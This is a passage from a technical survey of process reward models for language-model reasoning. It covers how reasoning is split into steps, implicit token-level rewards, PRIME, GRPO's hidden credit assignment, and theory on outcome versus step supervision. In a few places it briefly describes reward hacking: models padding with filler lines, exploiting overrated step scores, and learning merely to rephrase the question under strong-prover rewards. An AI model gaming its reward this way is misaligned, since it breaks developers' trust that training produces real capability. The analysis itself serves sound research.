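Free-form reasoning has no search calls or laboratory operations to mark its steps. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own uncertainty instead. It treats the probability the model gave each token it wrote as the model's confidence at that point, and ends a step wherever that confidence falls below a threshold.

To build their mathematics PRM, the researchers sampled 30 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K and MATH from a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral and removed duplicates. They then set the threshold so that about 2% of all tokens fell below it, or one cut every 50 tokens on average. They based the 2% on the claim that deep thinking makes up 2% of human thinking, for which they cite Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. This is a poor reason to choose a setting for a language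 model, though the setting may still work well.

The same model completed the solution eight times from the end of each step. As with Math-Shepherd's hard labels, a step was labeled 1 if at least one completion reached the correct answer. This produced 388,000 training samples. The threshold also determines how many completions are needed. A 500-token solution has about 10 cuts and needs 80 completions, while restarting after every token would take 4,000.

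Liu and colleagues report that model confidence is particularly high at line breaks, but their counts support this for only one of the three models they examined. If it were true in general, a rule that splits steps at newlines would place boundaries where the model is most confident.

| Model and type of token | Share of all tokens | Share of low-confidence tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, mathematics: newlines | 3.85% | 2.70% |
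| Llama, mathematics: newlines | 2.47% | 6.69% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, code: newlines | 6.99% | 11.79% |
| Mistral, mathematics: formulas | 3.85% | 21.03% |

For Llama, a newline is almost three times as likely as the average token to fall below the threshold. The result for formulas is more consistent, since Llama's figures are similar (3.7% of tokens and 20.24% of the uncertain ones). Splitting at uncertain tokens finds places where a solution can go wrong, but it often splits a calculation in the middle.

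For code, the researchers report that 80% of the uncertain tokens are in comments, which they interpret as a sign that the model is less certain when planning than when writing the program. They say comments make up 19% of all tokens. In their table, however, comments make up about 20% of lines and 74% of tokens, so they are only slightly overrepresented among the uncertain tokens.

Liu and colleagues tested the PRM by using it to guide a model's output. The model normally takes its most probable token each time (greedy decoding). When that token's probability falls below the threshold, the PRM scores several of the most likely candidates and the model continues with the highest-scoring one. In their example, the model is uncertain about the value of 1 + 1 when calculating 3 × (1 + 1), and the PRM should steer it to the right number. The table gives the accuracy of the Mistral-based model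 with different guides.

| Guide | Model the PRM started from | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.10% | 25.00% |
| Math-Shepherd | Mistral | 75.66% | 27.60% |
| AdaptiveStep | Mistral | 77.33% | 26.80% |
| AdaptiveStep | Llama 3.1 8B | 79.53% | 28.60% |

The headline gains, from 77.10% to 79.53% and from 25.00% to 28.60%, are in the last row, where the PRM started from a newer model than Math-Shepherd did. When both start from Mistral, AdaptiveStep leads by 1.7 points on GSM8K and trails by 0.8 points (four problems) on MATH500, so most of the apparent advantage comes from the base model.

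Other differences favored Math-Shepherd in some ways and AdaptiveStep in others. Math-Shepherd's training data came from several models and included problems from the MATH test set, though not the 500 in this test. But guided decoding requires scores at uncertain tokens in mid-sentence, which AdaptiveStep's PRM was trained to give and Math-Shepherd's was not. AdaptiveStep's data set also cost less than 70% as much as the rival data sets.

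Another AdaptiveStep experiment isolates the effect of boundaries better, because it keeps each PRM fixed and changes only the positions where the PRM gives scores. Each PRM chose among 64 answers, using scores from either the kind of position it was trained on or five random positions. The choice of positions made little difference to how well these PRMs ranked finished answers. AdaptiveStep's Llama-based PRM chose correctly 90.45% of the time with scores from uncertain tokens and 90.22% with scores from random positions. Its Mistral-based PRM did better at random positions (86.96% against 85.82%). Math-Shepherd chose correctly 86.50% of the time at line breaks and 86.20% at random positions.

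### Branching at high-entropy tokens

Entropy measures uncertainty over all the candidates for the next token, not just the one the model wrote:

$$H_t = -\sum_v P_t(v)\log P_t(v)$$

Here $P_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads out. *More Bang for the Buck* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ends a step wherever entropy exceeds 1.0. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give 0.69 and three give 1.10, so an even split between two tokens is not enough to end a step. The paper excludes symbols such as opening brackets, which can have high entropy without marking a decision.

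Their method, EDU-PRM, uses these points to generate training solutions as well as to divide them. At each point, the solution splits into two branches that begin with the two most probable tokens. Each branch continues greedily until the next uncertain point, so each problem produces a tree of solutions. A fragment's label depends on whether the solutions that pass through it reach the correct answer. The splits often fall on words such as "then", "if", "thus" and "so". The researchers produced 1.42 million training samples from 7,500 MATH problems.

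Cao and colleagues also retrained two rival methods on the same problems and base models, so their comparison is fairer than AdaptiveStep's. The table shows how often each 72-billion-parameter PRM correctly judged whether a ProcessBench solution was right as a whole, which is easier than locating the solution's first error.

| 72-billion-parameter PRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
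| Math-Shepherd, retrained | 74.5% | 77.8% | 71.0% |
| OmegaPRM, retrained | 90.5% | 79.8% | 66.1% |
| EDU-PRM | 94.2% | 88.4% | 77.2% |
| EDU-PRM with random sampling between cuts | 71.0% | 76.4% | 69.7% |

The version in the fourth row cuts at the same entropy threshold, but between cuts it samples tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one. This removes the whole advantage over Math-Shepherd, so the boundaries alone can't explain the lead. The gain probably came from combining these boundaries with greedy decoding. When the text between cuts is decoded greedily, two branches differ mainly in the choice at the fork, so the label reflects that choice more closely.

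The gains also depended on model size and task. At 7 billion parameters, EDU-PRM was less accurate than the retrained Math-Shepherd at judging solutions on all three sets, and it scored 51.7% on OlympiadBench, where guessing gives 50%. But it was better at choosing among 64 answers to MATH problems, scoring 50.6% to Math-Shepherd's 46.2%.

High entropy doesn't always mean that the reasoning could go in different directions. *RREDCoT* (2026) notes that it can also come from a choice between synonyms. For example, a model may give "so" and "thus" similar probabilities but write the same next line after either. The paper also argues against keyword rules, because words that look like turning points to a human reader may not be good places to assign credit. It combines rules with entropy by first splitting the text at generic markers such as newlines, then repeatedly merging the neighbouring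 segments with the lowest combined entropy until the desired number remains.

### Changing the boundaries during training

The most direct test of the pragmatic view is to train the same model with different boundaries. Gao, Li and colleagues did this in *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026), using a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Only the final answer earned a reward. A value model predicted the chance of success at each boundary, and all the tokens in a segment shared one advantage calculated from those predictions. They trained the model on geometry problems from Geo3K and tested it on Geo3K and two other sets. The last two rows below, from their main results, give the scores for GRPO, which uses no boundaries, and for the model before training.

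| Boundaries | Geo3K | LogicVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newlines | 41.60% | 46.09% | 42.13% |
| "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, as the prompt requires | 41.60% | 48.10% | 42.77% |
| After a fixed number of low-probability tokens | 44.43% | 44.97% | 41.62% |
| At the highest-entropy tokens | 52.75% | 47.30% | 45.81% |
| None (GRPO) | 51.58% | 45.86% | 44.80% |
| Before training | 42.60% | 39.15% | 30.58% |

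The choice of step boundaries mattered most on Geo3K, where entropy cuts scored eight points above the next-best method. Newlines and prompted steps left the model slightly worse on Geo3K than before training. The gaps were smaller on the other two sets, and prompted steps came first on LogicVista. On Geo3K, the best boundaries beat GRPO, which uses no segmentation, by only about a point, while the worst scored ten points below it.

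But the experiment changed the number of boundaries as well as their position. Gao and colleagues placed boundaries at the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, so their "reasoning steps" average just over three tokens, too short to be complete thoughts. The result may be evidence for frequent boundaries as much as for well-placed ones, though accuracy on Geo3K fell when they raised the share above 30%.

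Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, allow a segment to be any run of tokens, even one that is not complete in meaning. They estimate the value at each boundary from repeated completions, as Math-Shepherd does, and use the change in value across a segment as that segment's advantage. For short solutions, they place a boundary after every few "cutpoints", which are tokens whose probability falls below a threshold.

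In experiments training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, segments of two cutpoints did slightly better than segments of five, and segments of 100 did much worse. The position of the boundaries also mattered. Segments of five cutpoints beat both segments split at line breaks and three equal segments, even though the equal segments used more completions. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) reports a similar advantage for adaptive boundaries over six equal segments. It also reports that very fine segments slowed training, because the extra computation outweighed the benefit of more precise credit.

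Another result from Guo and colleagues suggests that segments explain only part of their method's gain over GRPO. The method applies each segment's advantage only to its low-probability tokens, and it reached 56.7%, against 45.7% for GRPO. When they applied the same restriction to GRPO, still with one reward for the whole answer, its score rose to 53.6%. Choosing which tokens to update thus closed 7.9 points of the 11-point gap without any segments.

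For long reasoning, Guo and colleagues went back to cutting after a fixed number of tokens, because they expected a long segment to almost always contain some uncertain tokens. With a limit of about 2,000 tokens, their model scored 73.6% on MATH500, compared with 62.0% for GRPO, which uses a single reward. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the lead shrank to less than one percentage point (84.8% compared with 84.0%).

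### Merging steps in a PRM's training data

In *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the steps that a PRM learns from. They started with the human-labelled steps of PRM800K, many of which they considered redundant. They merged neighbouring steps, gave each merged step the label of the last original step in it, and trained first on the merged steps and then on the originals.

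When steps were merged in pairs, the PRM's average accuracy in choosing among answers improved in all twelve combinations of base model, training loss and test set. Eleven of the gains were below two points, and the largest was 3.4 points. When steps were merged in groups of four, accuracy with one of the three training losses did not improve on one test set and was lower than with the original steps on the other. Modest merging seems at least harmless, but the merged steps were added to the originals, so the PRM also had more training data.

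Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report a far larger effect. They also added merged pairs to the steps of PRM800K, partly to make doubtful boundaries matter less and partly so that a later step could make up for an earlier mistake. Their PRMs guided a model by choosing each next step from several candidates. With two candidates, the ordinary PRM reached 70.0% and the one trained with merged pairs 72.2%. With 24 candidates, the ordinary PRM fell to 57.7% while the other rose to 80.0%.

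Step size is only one possible cause of that gap. The merged pairs added data and changed what counts as a good step. During the search, the researchers also counted a completed formula as a step, while the PRMs had learned from whole lines, and this mismatch may have hurt the ordinary PRM more. The test was probably small, since every accuracy they report is a multiple of 1/90. When the labels came from automatic search instead of humans, the gap for the same generator was only 2.2 points with 512 candidates. Neither this experiment nor the one by Hu and colleagues held the amount of training data constant, so neither isolates the effect of step size.

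### Which labels tolerate arbitrary cuts

Estimates of value tolerate arbitrary cuts because a model can continue from any prefix. If $V(s_k)$ is the value at boundary $k$ and a solution has $K$ segments, their advantages add up to the same total wherever the cuts fall:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k)\big)=V(s_K)-V(s_0)$$

In the earlier example of adding the numbers from 1 to 20, the value was 7/8 after the first line and 2/8 after the second. Suppose it was 6/8 before the first line. The first line then has an advantage of +1/8 and the second −5/8. If the two lines were treated as a single step, that step would have an advantage of −4/8. Merging them unfairly penalises the good first line, but the score is still accurate for the two lines together.

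Smaller steps locate the drop more precisely, but they require more accurate value estimates. With nine completions at each boundary, as Guo and colleagues used for short solutions, the standard error of a value can be as high as 0.17, and that of the difference between two values as high as 0.24. If a developer divides a drop of 0.6 among ten small segments, most of the differences will be too small to distinguish from sampling error. Cutting at uncertain tokens helps because the value is more likely to change there, so fewer completions go to stretches where the value stays the same.

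A step must contain a complete claim before its validity can be judged, and cutting where the model is uncertain doesn't guarantee one. One of the uncertain tokens that Liu and colleagues list is in a sentence that ends with "3 + 3 = 6", and a cut just before the 6 would leave a judge with an incomplete equation. The tolerance for random cut positions can't be assumed to extend to such judges, because all the PRMs in that test learned from completions. FaithMed and BioPRM rely on judgements of validity, and both use steps that end with a complete action.

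Some systems combine uncertainty cuts with a separate PRM. *PRPO* (2026) cuts at the largest spikes in entropy, keeping the cuts a minimum distance apart, and scores each segment with a PRM. The method is designed so that boundaries don't depend on the model writing "Step" before each part, and the paper argues that the spikes are reliable semantic boundaries. Cutting at spikes is safe enough if the PRM estimates value, but if it judges validity, a spike inside a formula will leave it with half a claim to judge. Moving every cut to the end of its sentence would prevent this, but the boundaries would then depend on punctuation again.

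## Scoring every token: value estimates and implicit rewards

A developer can score value, the model's chance of reaching the right answer, after every token, without deciding where steps end. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues for training on such scores because reasoning doesn't divide naturally into steps, whereas tokens are easy to tell apart. The paper also argues that correctness is an ambiguous basis for rewards, because a wrong step can help a model by ruling out an approach.

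Token-level scores are hard to get because labelling every token by hand costs too much and sampling completions after each one takes too much compute. Cui and colleagues, like most researchers who take this position, instead train a model to predict the scores, using only the correctness of final answers as labels.

### Why the total doesn't depend on the cuts

Take a segment's reward to be its advantage, the change in value across it. As noted earlier, these rewards add up to the same total wherever the cuts fall. The reason is that the value at the boundary between two neighbouring segments cancels:

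$$\big(V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k)\big)+\big(V(s_{k+2})-V(s_{k+1})\big)=V(s_{k+2})-V(s_k)$$

The right-hand side is the reward the two would have received as one segment. Merging segments until the whole solution is a single segment leaves the total reward unchanged. The value at the end of a solution is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the total is this final value minus the model's chance of success before it started.

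Suppose a model has a 0.50 chance of solving a problem. It writes four lines, and its chances after each line are 0.55, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.00, respectively.

| Segments | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Four lines | +0.05, −0.40, −0.05, −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Two pairs of lines | −0.35, −0.15 | −0.50 |
| The whole solution | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Cutting the solution into smaller pieces locates the blame more precisely but leaves the total unchanged. The bottom row is ordinary outcome supervision with a baseline of 0.50. Cutting after every token would be finer than the top row, and might show that nearly all of the −0.40 falls on a single wrong number in the second line.

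Rewarding changes in value also removes the incentive to pad that appeared in *ScalePRM*, because a harmless extra line doesn't change the value and so receives no reward. If the reward were the value itself, three filler lines written at a value of 0.55 would add 1.65 to the total reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a related problem with ordinary PRMs. When training adds up the scores of all later steps, the PRM's errors accumulate, and the model can exploit steps whose scores are too high.

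If the values are exact and belong to the model in training, the cuts don't change the average update, whether they make one segment, four or 500. The basic update rule weights each token by an advantage. Subtracting a quantity that depends only on the text before that token doesn't change the average update, and neither does replacing the final outcome with its expected value at some later point. Finer segments do reduce noise. In the example, the tokens of the first line are no longer penalized for the second, so training can estimate the same average update from fewer rollouts. Estimated values add errors, which can cancel this benefit.

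### Verifiers that predict after every token

Cobbe and colleagues trained an early version of this idea in 2021, a token-level verifier. Every token was given the final answer's label, so even the sound opening of a failed answer was labelled wrong, but training averages over many answers. If 40 of 100 answers that begin in much the same way turn out right, the best prediction at that point is 0.40, which is the value of that opening. They also trained a verifier that made only one prediction per answer. It learned faster at first but soon overfitted, and the token-level verifier ended up more accurate.

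*AutoPSV* (2024) states as a theorem that an optimally trained outcome verifier's score for a partial solution estimates its value, the likelihood of eventually reaching a correct answer. To label steps, the method computes the relative change in this score across each step and takes the first sufficiently large drop as the first error. In the example above, the score falls by 73% across the second line, so a threshold of 50% would mark that line as the mistake. The method doesn't need human step labels or model-generated completions from each step.

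### Implicit process reward models

A verifier normally needs an extra output for its score. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, obtain the score from the token probabilities of an ordinary language model instead. They compare a model in training, $\pi_\phi$, with a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the same model before training. The reward of an answer $y$ is

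$$r_\phi(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale. In the version that proved most economical with data, training converts this reward into a predicted probability that the answer is right and compares the prediction with the outcome. Correct answers push the reward up and incorrect ones push it down. Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, the reward splits into one term per token:

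$$r_\phi(y_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the text before token $t$, including the problem. With $\beta = 0.05$, a token's reward is about +0.035 if the trained model gives it a probability of 0.40 and the reference model gives it 0.20, and about −0.069 if those probabilities are 0.05 and 0.20. The running total of these rewards serves as the value, and each token's reward is the change in that total. The rewards therefore sum to the same total however the text is divided into steps, although this total is on a logarithmic scale and is not a probability of success.

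Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit PRM, because training it involves only outcome labels. They trained theirs on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. It was better at choosing among 64 answers to each MATH problem than their reimplementations of Math-Shepherd and AutoPSV. It also required much less computation, since collecting labels the Math-Shepherd way takes about 39 times as much as training an ORM.

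Yuan and colleagues were surprised that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training brought no improvement. But Math-Shepherd also derives its labels from final answers, by sampling completions, so they may add little to the outcome labels. Human judgements of each step's validity would have been a harder test of whether step labels help. Success at choosing between finished answers is also weak evidence that a model scores individual tokens correctly, because it can rank whole answers well while crediting the wrong parts of them.

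### PRIME: updating the rewards during training

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the outputs of the model in training change. Retraining a PRM that depends on step labels would require repeatedly labelling new rollouts. An implicit PRM can be retrained using only outcomes, which reinforcement learning on verifiable problems already produces. Cui and colleagues built their method, PRIME, around this advantage.

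PRIME starts with three copies of one language model: the policy (the model that learns to solve problems), the implicit PRM and the reference model. The PRM and the reference are identical at this point, so every token gets a reward of zero. In each round the policy generates four answers to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers. PRIME drops the problems that are too easy or too hard, then trains the PRM on the outcomes of the rest. Finally, it updates the policy with an advantage that combines the outcome with the token rewards from the current position to the end of the answer.

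Cui and colleagues added these rewards to four reinforcement-learning algorithms. One of them, RLOO, resembles GRPO but uses the mean reward of the other answers in the group as its baseline. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks after 240 training steps. The model scored 28.8 before reinforcement learning.

| Algorithm | Outcome rewards only | With PRIME |
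|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

With RLOO, PRIME reached the outcome-only run's training reward in 40% of the steps. It reached an average of 43.9 after 592 steps, but the researchers didn't run the outcome-only version for that long. According to the abstract, the final model beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on all seven benchmarks while using 10% of that model's training data, but in the detailed results PRIME is slightly behind on MATH-500, at 79.2 against 79.8.

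Updating the PRM during training mattered a great deal. A fixed PRM started with high accuracy but gradually lost it, while the updated ones improved. Training the PRM on 500,000 extra samples beforehand made the results worse, perhaps because those samples came from other models. In a separate run that skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples, PRIME improved quickly but levelled off after about 50 training steps. Cui and colleagues suspect the answers had become too similar.

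It is less clear that the gains come from token-level credit. Let $r_o(y)$ be the outcome and $v_\phi$ the running total of implicit rewards. In the simplest version of PRIME, which builds on REINFORCE, the advantage of token $t$ is the outcome plus all the implicit rewards from that token onwards. Those rewards add up to a difference between two running totals:

$$A_t=r_o(y)+v_\phi(y)-v_\phi(y_{<t})$$

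Cui and colleagues compared this with using the implicit PRM only as a baseline:

$$A'_t=r_o(y)-v_\phi(y_{<t})$$

The first version averaged 37.8 and the second 36.6, and the PRIME paper concludes that implicit PRMs work better as reward models than as value models. But the two formulas differ only by $v_\phi(y)$, the score of the complete answer, which is the same for every token in it. The extra 1.2 points therefore can't come from dividing credit better among the tokens. The remaining term, $v_\phi(y_{<t})$, depends only on the text before the token, so it affects the noise in the update but not its average. On average, then, the first version trains the policy on the outcome plus an ORM's score for the whole answer. The gains may be real, but they are poor evidence that a model learns more when each token has its own reward.

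### Learning a value for every prefix

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) criticises implicit PRMs for a mismatch between training and use. Training constrains only the sum of the token rewards, while reinforcement learning uses them one by one. If a correct answer has two lines and its total reward should be 2, then line rewards of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 5 and −3 all fit the training label equally well. The model may therefore put the reward on formatting or some other feature that happens to accompany correct answers.

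Their alternative, the implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM), keeps the ratio of probabilities but trains it at every token. It scores the prefix that ends at token $t$ by the average log-ratio so far:

$$\bar v_\phi(t)=\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}$$

Training pushes this score above a margin at every prefix of a correct answer and below the negative of that margin at every prefix of an incorrect one. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier similarly, but here the score comes from token probabilities. Gao and colleagues caution that the scores aren't calibrated probabilities, partly because of the margin and partly because they train on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The token-level training signal is a difference in total log-ratio, so it isn't a difference in the chance of success either.

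The table compares IPVRM with earlier methods. The first two result columns show the average F1 for finding the first error on ProcessBench. The last three show average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems after reinforcement learning.

| Base model | Implicit PRM, F1 | IPVRM, F1 | GRPO | PRIME | GRPO with IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
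| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 33.5 | 34.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

IPVRM found errors better than the implicit PRM on all four models, which supports the criticism. The two were much closer at choosing among finished answers. With Qwen3-8B, IPVRM averaged 46.8% and the implicit PRM 46.7%. This would fit if the implicit PRM scores whole answers correctly but divides those scores incorrectly among the tokens. PRIME did worse than plain GRPO on both Llama models, so its advantage doesn't carry over to every model.

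Even so, an F1 of 45.6 is far below the 70.4 that R-PRM reached after training on human step labels. ProcessBench also requires a model to identify the step containing the first error, so Gao and colleagues had to add up the log-ratios within each of the benchmark's steps. IPVRM therefore needs step boundaries for this evaluation, although it can be trained without them.

Gao and colleagues also tried giving some prefixes more weight in training. With Qwen3-0.6B, emphasizing early prefixes raised the ProcessBench F1 from 39.1 to 40.1, and emphasizing late prefixes raised accuracy in choosing among answers to MATH problems from 45.2% to 46.5%. Late prefixes contain most of the answer, so emphasizing them helps more with judging the whole answer, while emphasizing early ones helps to detect where the reasoning first goes wrong.

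Unlike step scores, token scores can also cover alternatives the policy didn't choose, because an implicit reward model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Gao and colleagues used these scores to update the most likely alternatives at each position along with the chosen token, without extra rollouts. This raised the Qwen3-8B average from 36.3 to 37.7, but the other three models gained only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

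### The process rewards already in GRPO

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* proves that GRPO assigns token-level credit whenever several rollouts begin with the same tokens, even though it gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

In the earlier group of eight answers with two right, tokens get about +1.73 in right answers and −0.58 in wrong ones. If three of the eight answers, including both right ones, share their first line, that line receives +1.73 twice and −0.58 once, a total of 2.89, or 0.96 per answer. We could instead treat the line as a step and set its reward to the success rate of the answers that contain it, which is 2/3. Normalising that rate as GRPO normalises any reward also gives 0.96.

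GRPO thus behaves as if it had estimated the value of the shared prefix from three completions. The rollouts themselves determine the segments, since a segment ends wherever two rollouts diverge. The proof assumes that the loss averages over all tokens in the group, as it does in common software, rather than within each rollout first. It also assumes that the model is updated only once per batch of rollouts.

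In the paper's experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems, only 12 of 6,700 groups of six answers had no shared prefixes, and all 1,100 groups of 36 had some. But a shared prefix can be just the opening words, and everything after the point where an answer becomes unique gets only the outcome reward. The shared portion grew during training as accuracy levelled off, so the hidden PRM was most detailed when the model had the least left to learn.

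The paper also argues that GRPO is flawed because it counts a shared opening once for each answer that contains it. In one example, six answers earn rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 1. The last three share an opening whose mean reward is 0.33, below the group's mean of 0.42. The opening therefore gets an advantage of −0.22, which the update applies three times, even though the opening also led to the highest-scoring answer. The proposed fix, λ-GRPO, divides each shared token's contribution by the number of answers that share it.

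The negative advantage is correct when judged by value, because answers with that opening did worse on average. The basic update rule also calls for counting it three times, since prefixes that the model writes often should weigh more. λ-GRPO departs from that rule so that the model doesn't abandon or settle on a common opening too soon. In the paper's experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached an average accuracy of 55.8% with λ-GRPO, compared with 48.4% with plain GRPO. When a penalty kept the model close to its starting point, the figures were 57.4% and 53.9%. The model had scored 51.8% before training, so part of the gap without the penalty came from plain GRPO making the model worse. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, λ-GRPO was ahead in one setting and slightly behind in the other.

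The theorem is more useful than the fix for the dispute over steps, because it shows that the difference between outcome and process rewards depends on how much the rollouts overlap. A developer who wants finer-grained credit from outcome rewards can deliberately make the model branch from shared prefixes, as EDU-PRM does when it builds a tree of solutions.

### Whether learning requires step rewards

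If outcomes already contain information about steps, step labels might be a convenience rather than a necessity. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a version of this claim for offline learning, where the learner works from a fixed collection of past solutions. The learner sees $n$ solutions of $H$ steps each, together with the total reward of each solution but not the rewards of its steps. It chooses the step-reward function $\hat r$ whose sums best match the totals. For any policy $\pi$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

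$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

$J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected reward, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the expected reward according to $\hat r$, and the symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. $C$ measures how well the data cover the policy's behaviour. It is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ reaches a state and takes a given step there, and how often the policy that wrote the data, $\pi_{\text{off}}$, does the same. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

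- The solutions are independent samples from one policy.
- The total reward lies between 0 and 1 and is the sum of true step rewards.
- The set of candidate reward functions, $\mathcal R$, contains the true one.
- What happens after a state depends only on that state, not on how the learner reached it.

The bound is useful only if $C$ is small. Outcome data are then as good as step data, apart from a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. This is surprising because a reward function could overrate one step and underrate another while still getting the total right. The proof relies on many solutions passing through the same state by different routes. Errors before that state are then followed by many different continuations, so they can't always cancel the errors after it.

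Text generation fits this picture badly because the state is everything written so far, and two solutions that have diverged never share a state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in their analysis of a training method that treats tokens as steps, that covering states then amounts to covering whole solutions. If a policy gives each of 100 tokens in a solution a probability 10% higher than the old policy did, the ratio for that solution is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. The theorem therefore guarantees very little here. This doesn't put outcome labels at a disadvantage, because learning from step rewards also needs good coverage in the worst case.

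Most reinforcement learning for reasoning is online, meaning that the model learns from fresh attempts. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that the equivalence can fail in this setting. It gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes under suitable conditions, but it also presents a two-step problem where learning from outcomes takes a number of samples exponential in $d$, the number of unknown parameters in the reward. Known methods that use step rewards need about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. This example rules out a general theorem that step rewards are never needed, but it is artificial, and nobody has shown that mathematical reasoning resembles it.

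Both papers also take the total reward as the goal. Making every step valid is a different goal, and more outcome data wouldn't achieve it, because a solution with invalid steps can still reach the right answer.

Jia and colleagues also prove two theorems about which quantity to use as a step reward. If the reward is the advantage under any fixed policy, the best policy for that reward is also the best for the original task. In text generation this holds because the values cancel when the rewards are added up, leaving the outcome minus a constant for each problem. If the reward is instead $Q$, the expected success after the step, this guarantee can fail. They construct a task in which the policy that maximises $Q$ rewards scores at least 1/3 below the best possible policy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

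### Whose chance of success?

Math-Shepherd and similar methods score each step by the chance of success after it. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) report that automated PRMs had so far improved on ORMs by only 1 to 2%, especially when used as rewards in reinforcement learning. They attribute the small gains to the quantity being scored, and propose rewarding progress instead, which is how much a step changes the chance of success.

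Setlur and colleagues give an example from beam search, which extends several partial solutions and keeps the best. The search holds two partial solutions with values of 0.60 and 0.30, and the model proposes three next steps for each. The steps from the first lead to values of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.70, and those from the second lead to 0.50, 0.35 and 0.25. A search that keeps the two highest values selects 0.70 and 0.55, although the step to 0.55 lowered the value from 0.60. It discards the step from 0.30 to 0.50, which made the most progress. They therefore combine progress with expected success.

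Setlur and colleagues also argue that the chance of success shouldn't be estimated using the model in training. Rewards based on that model's own progress give the same update as outcomes alone, because its values cancel. They instead measure progress with a different model, which they call the prover, and reward each step only for the progress made in that step. If a step also got credit for all later progress, the prover's values would cancel too, and the average update would again match outcome supervision.

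A stronger prover isn't necessarily better. In another example, the task is to solve 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. One attempt starts by eliminating y, while another falsely claims that the equations imply 10x + 9y = 25. A very capable prover corrects the mistake and still finds the right answer, x = 1 and y = 7. Its chance of success is the same after both steps, so both get a reward of zero. A less capable prover succeeds only after the good step, so the two steps get different rewards. When Setlur and colleagues used the expected success of strong provers as the reward in training, the model learned merely to rephrase the question, because a strong prover can succeed from a rephrased question too.

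Setlur and colleagues recommend a prover that can distinguish the model's good steps from its bad ones without differing from it too much. The prover can be the model itself, given a few attempts at each problem instead of one, or even a weaker model. They tested the approach on Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Compared with an ORM, it improved search accuracy by more than 8% and made reinforcement learning about six times as sample-efficient. These gains are much larger than 1 to 2%, but they don't show that steps are dispensable. The experiments were about what to score, and they always divided solutions at line breaks, so they didn't test where to put the boundaries.

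The pair of equations also illustrates the main objection to replacing judgements of steps with estimates of value. The claim that 10x + 9y = 25 is false whichever model continues from it, yet its score ranges from a heavy penalty to no penalty depending on the model. The problem grows as models get better at correcting themselves. If a mistake lowers a model's chance of success only from 0.98 to 0.97, eight completions will usually all succeed both before and after it, so the score won't change. Uesato and colleagues found that an outcome-trained model agreed well with human step labels, but they tested it on grade-school problems, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

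Setlur and colleagues accept this consequence. They argue that process rewards shouldn't mainly measure correctness, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer. This is reasonable if the goal of training is more right answers, but it doesn't help someone who wants to find the errors in a solution or to get a chain of reasoning that people can check and trust.

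Learned token scores also depend on which model's continuations they describe, even when nobody chose that model deliberately. According to Cui and colleagues, an implicit PRM's values are expectations over the reference model's continuations. IPVRM's values refer to the policy that generated its training rollouts. Gao and colleagues keep retraining IPVRM because the same prefix can become more or less promising as that policy changes. A developer can thus train on token values without defining a step, but still has to choose which model the values refer to.

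## On-policy distillation: a teacher model scores every token

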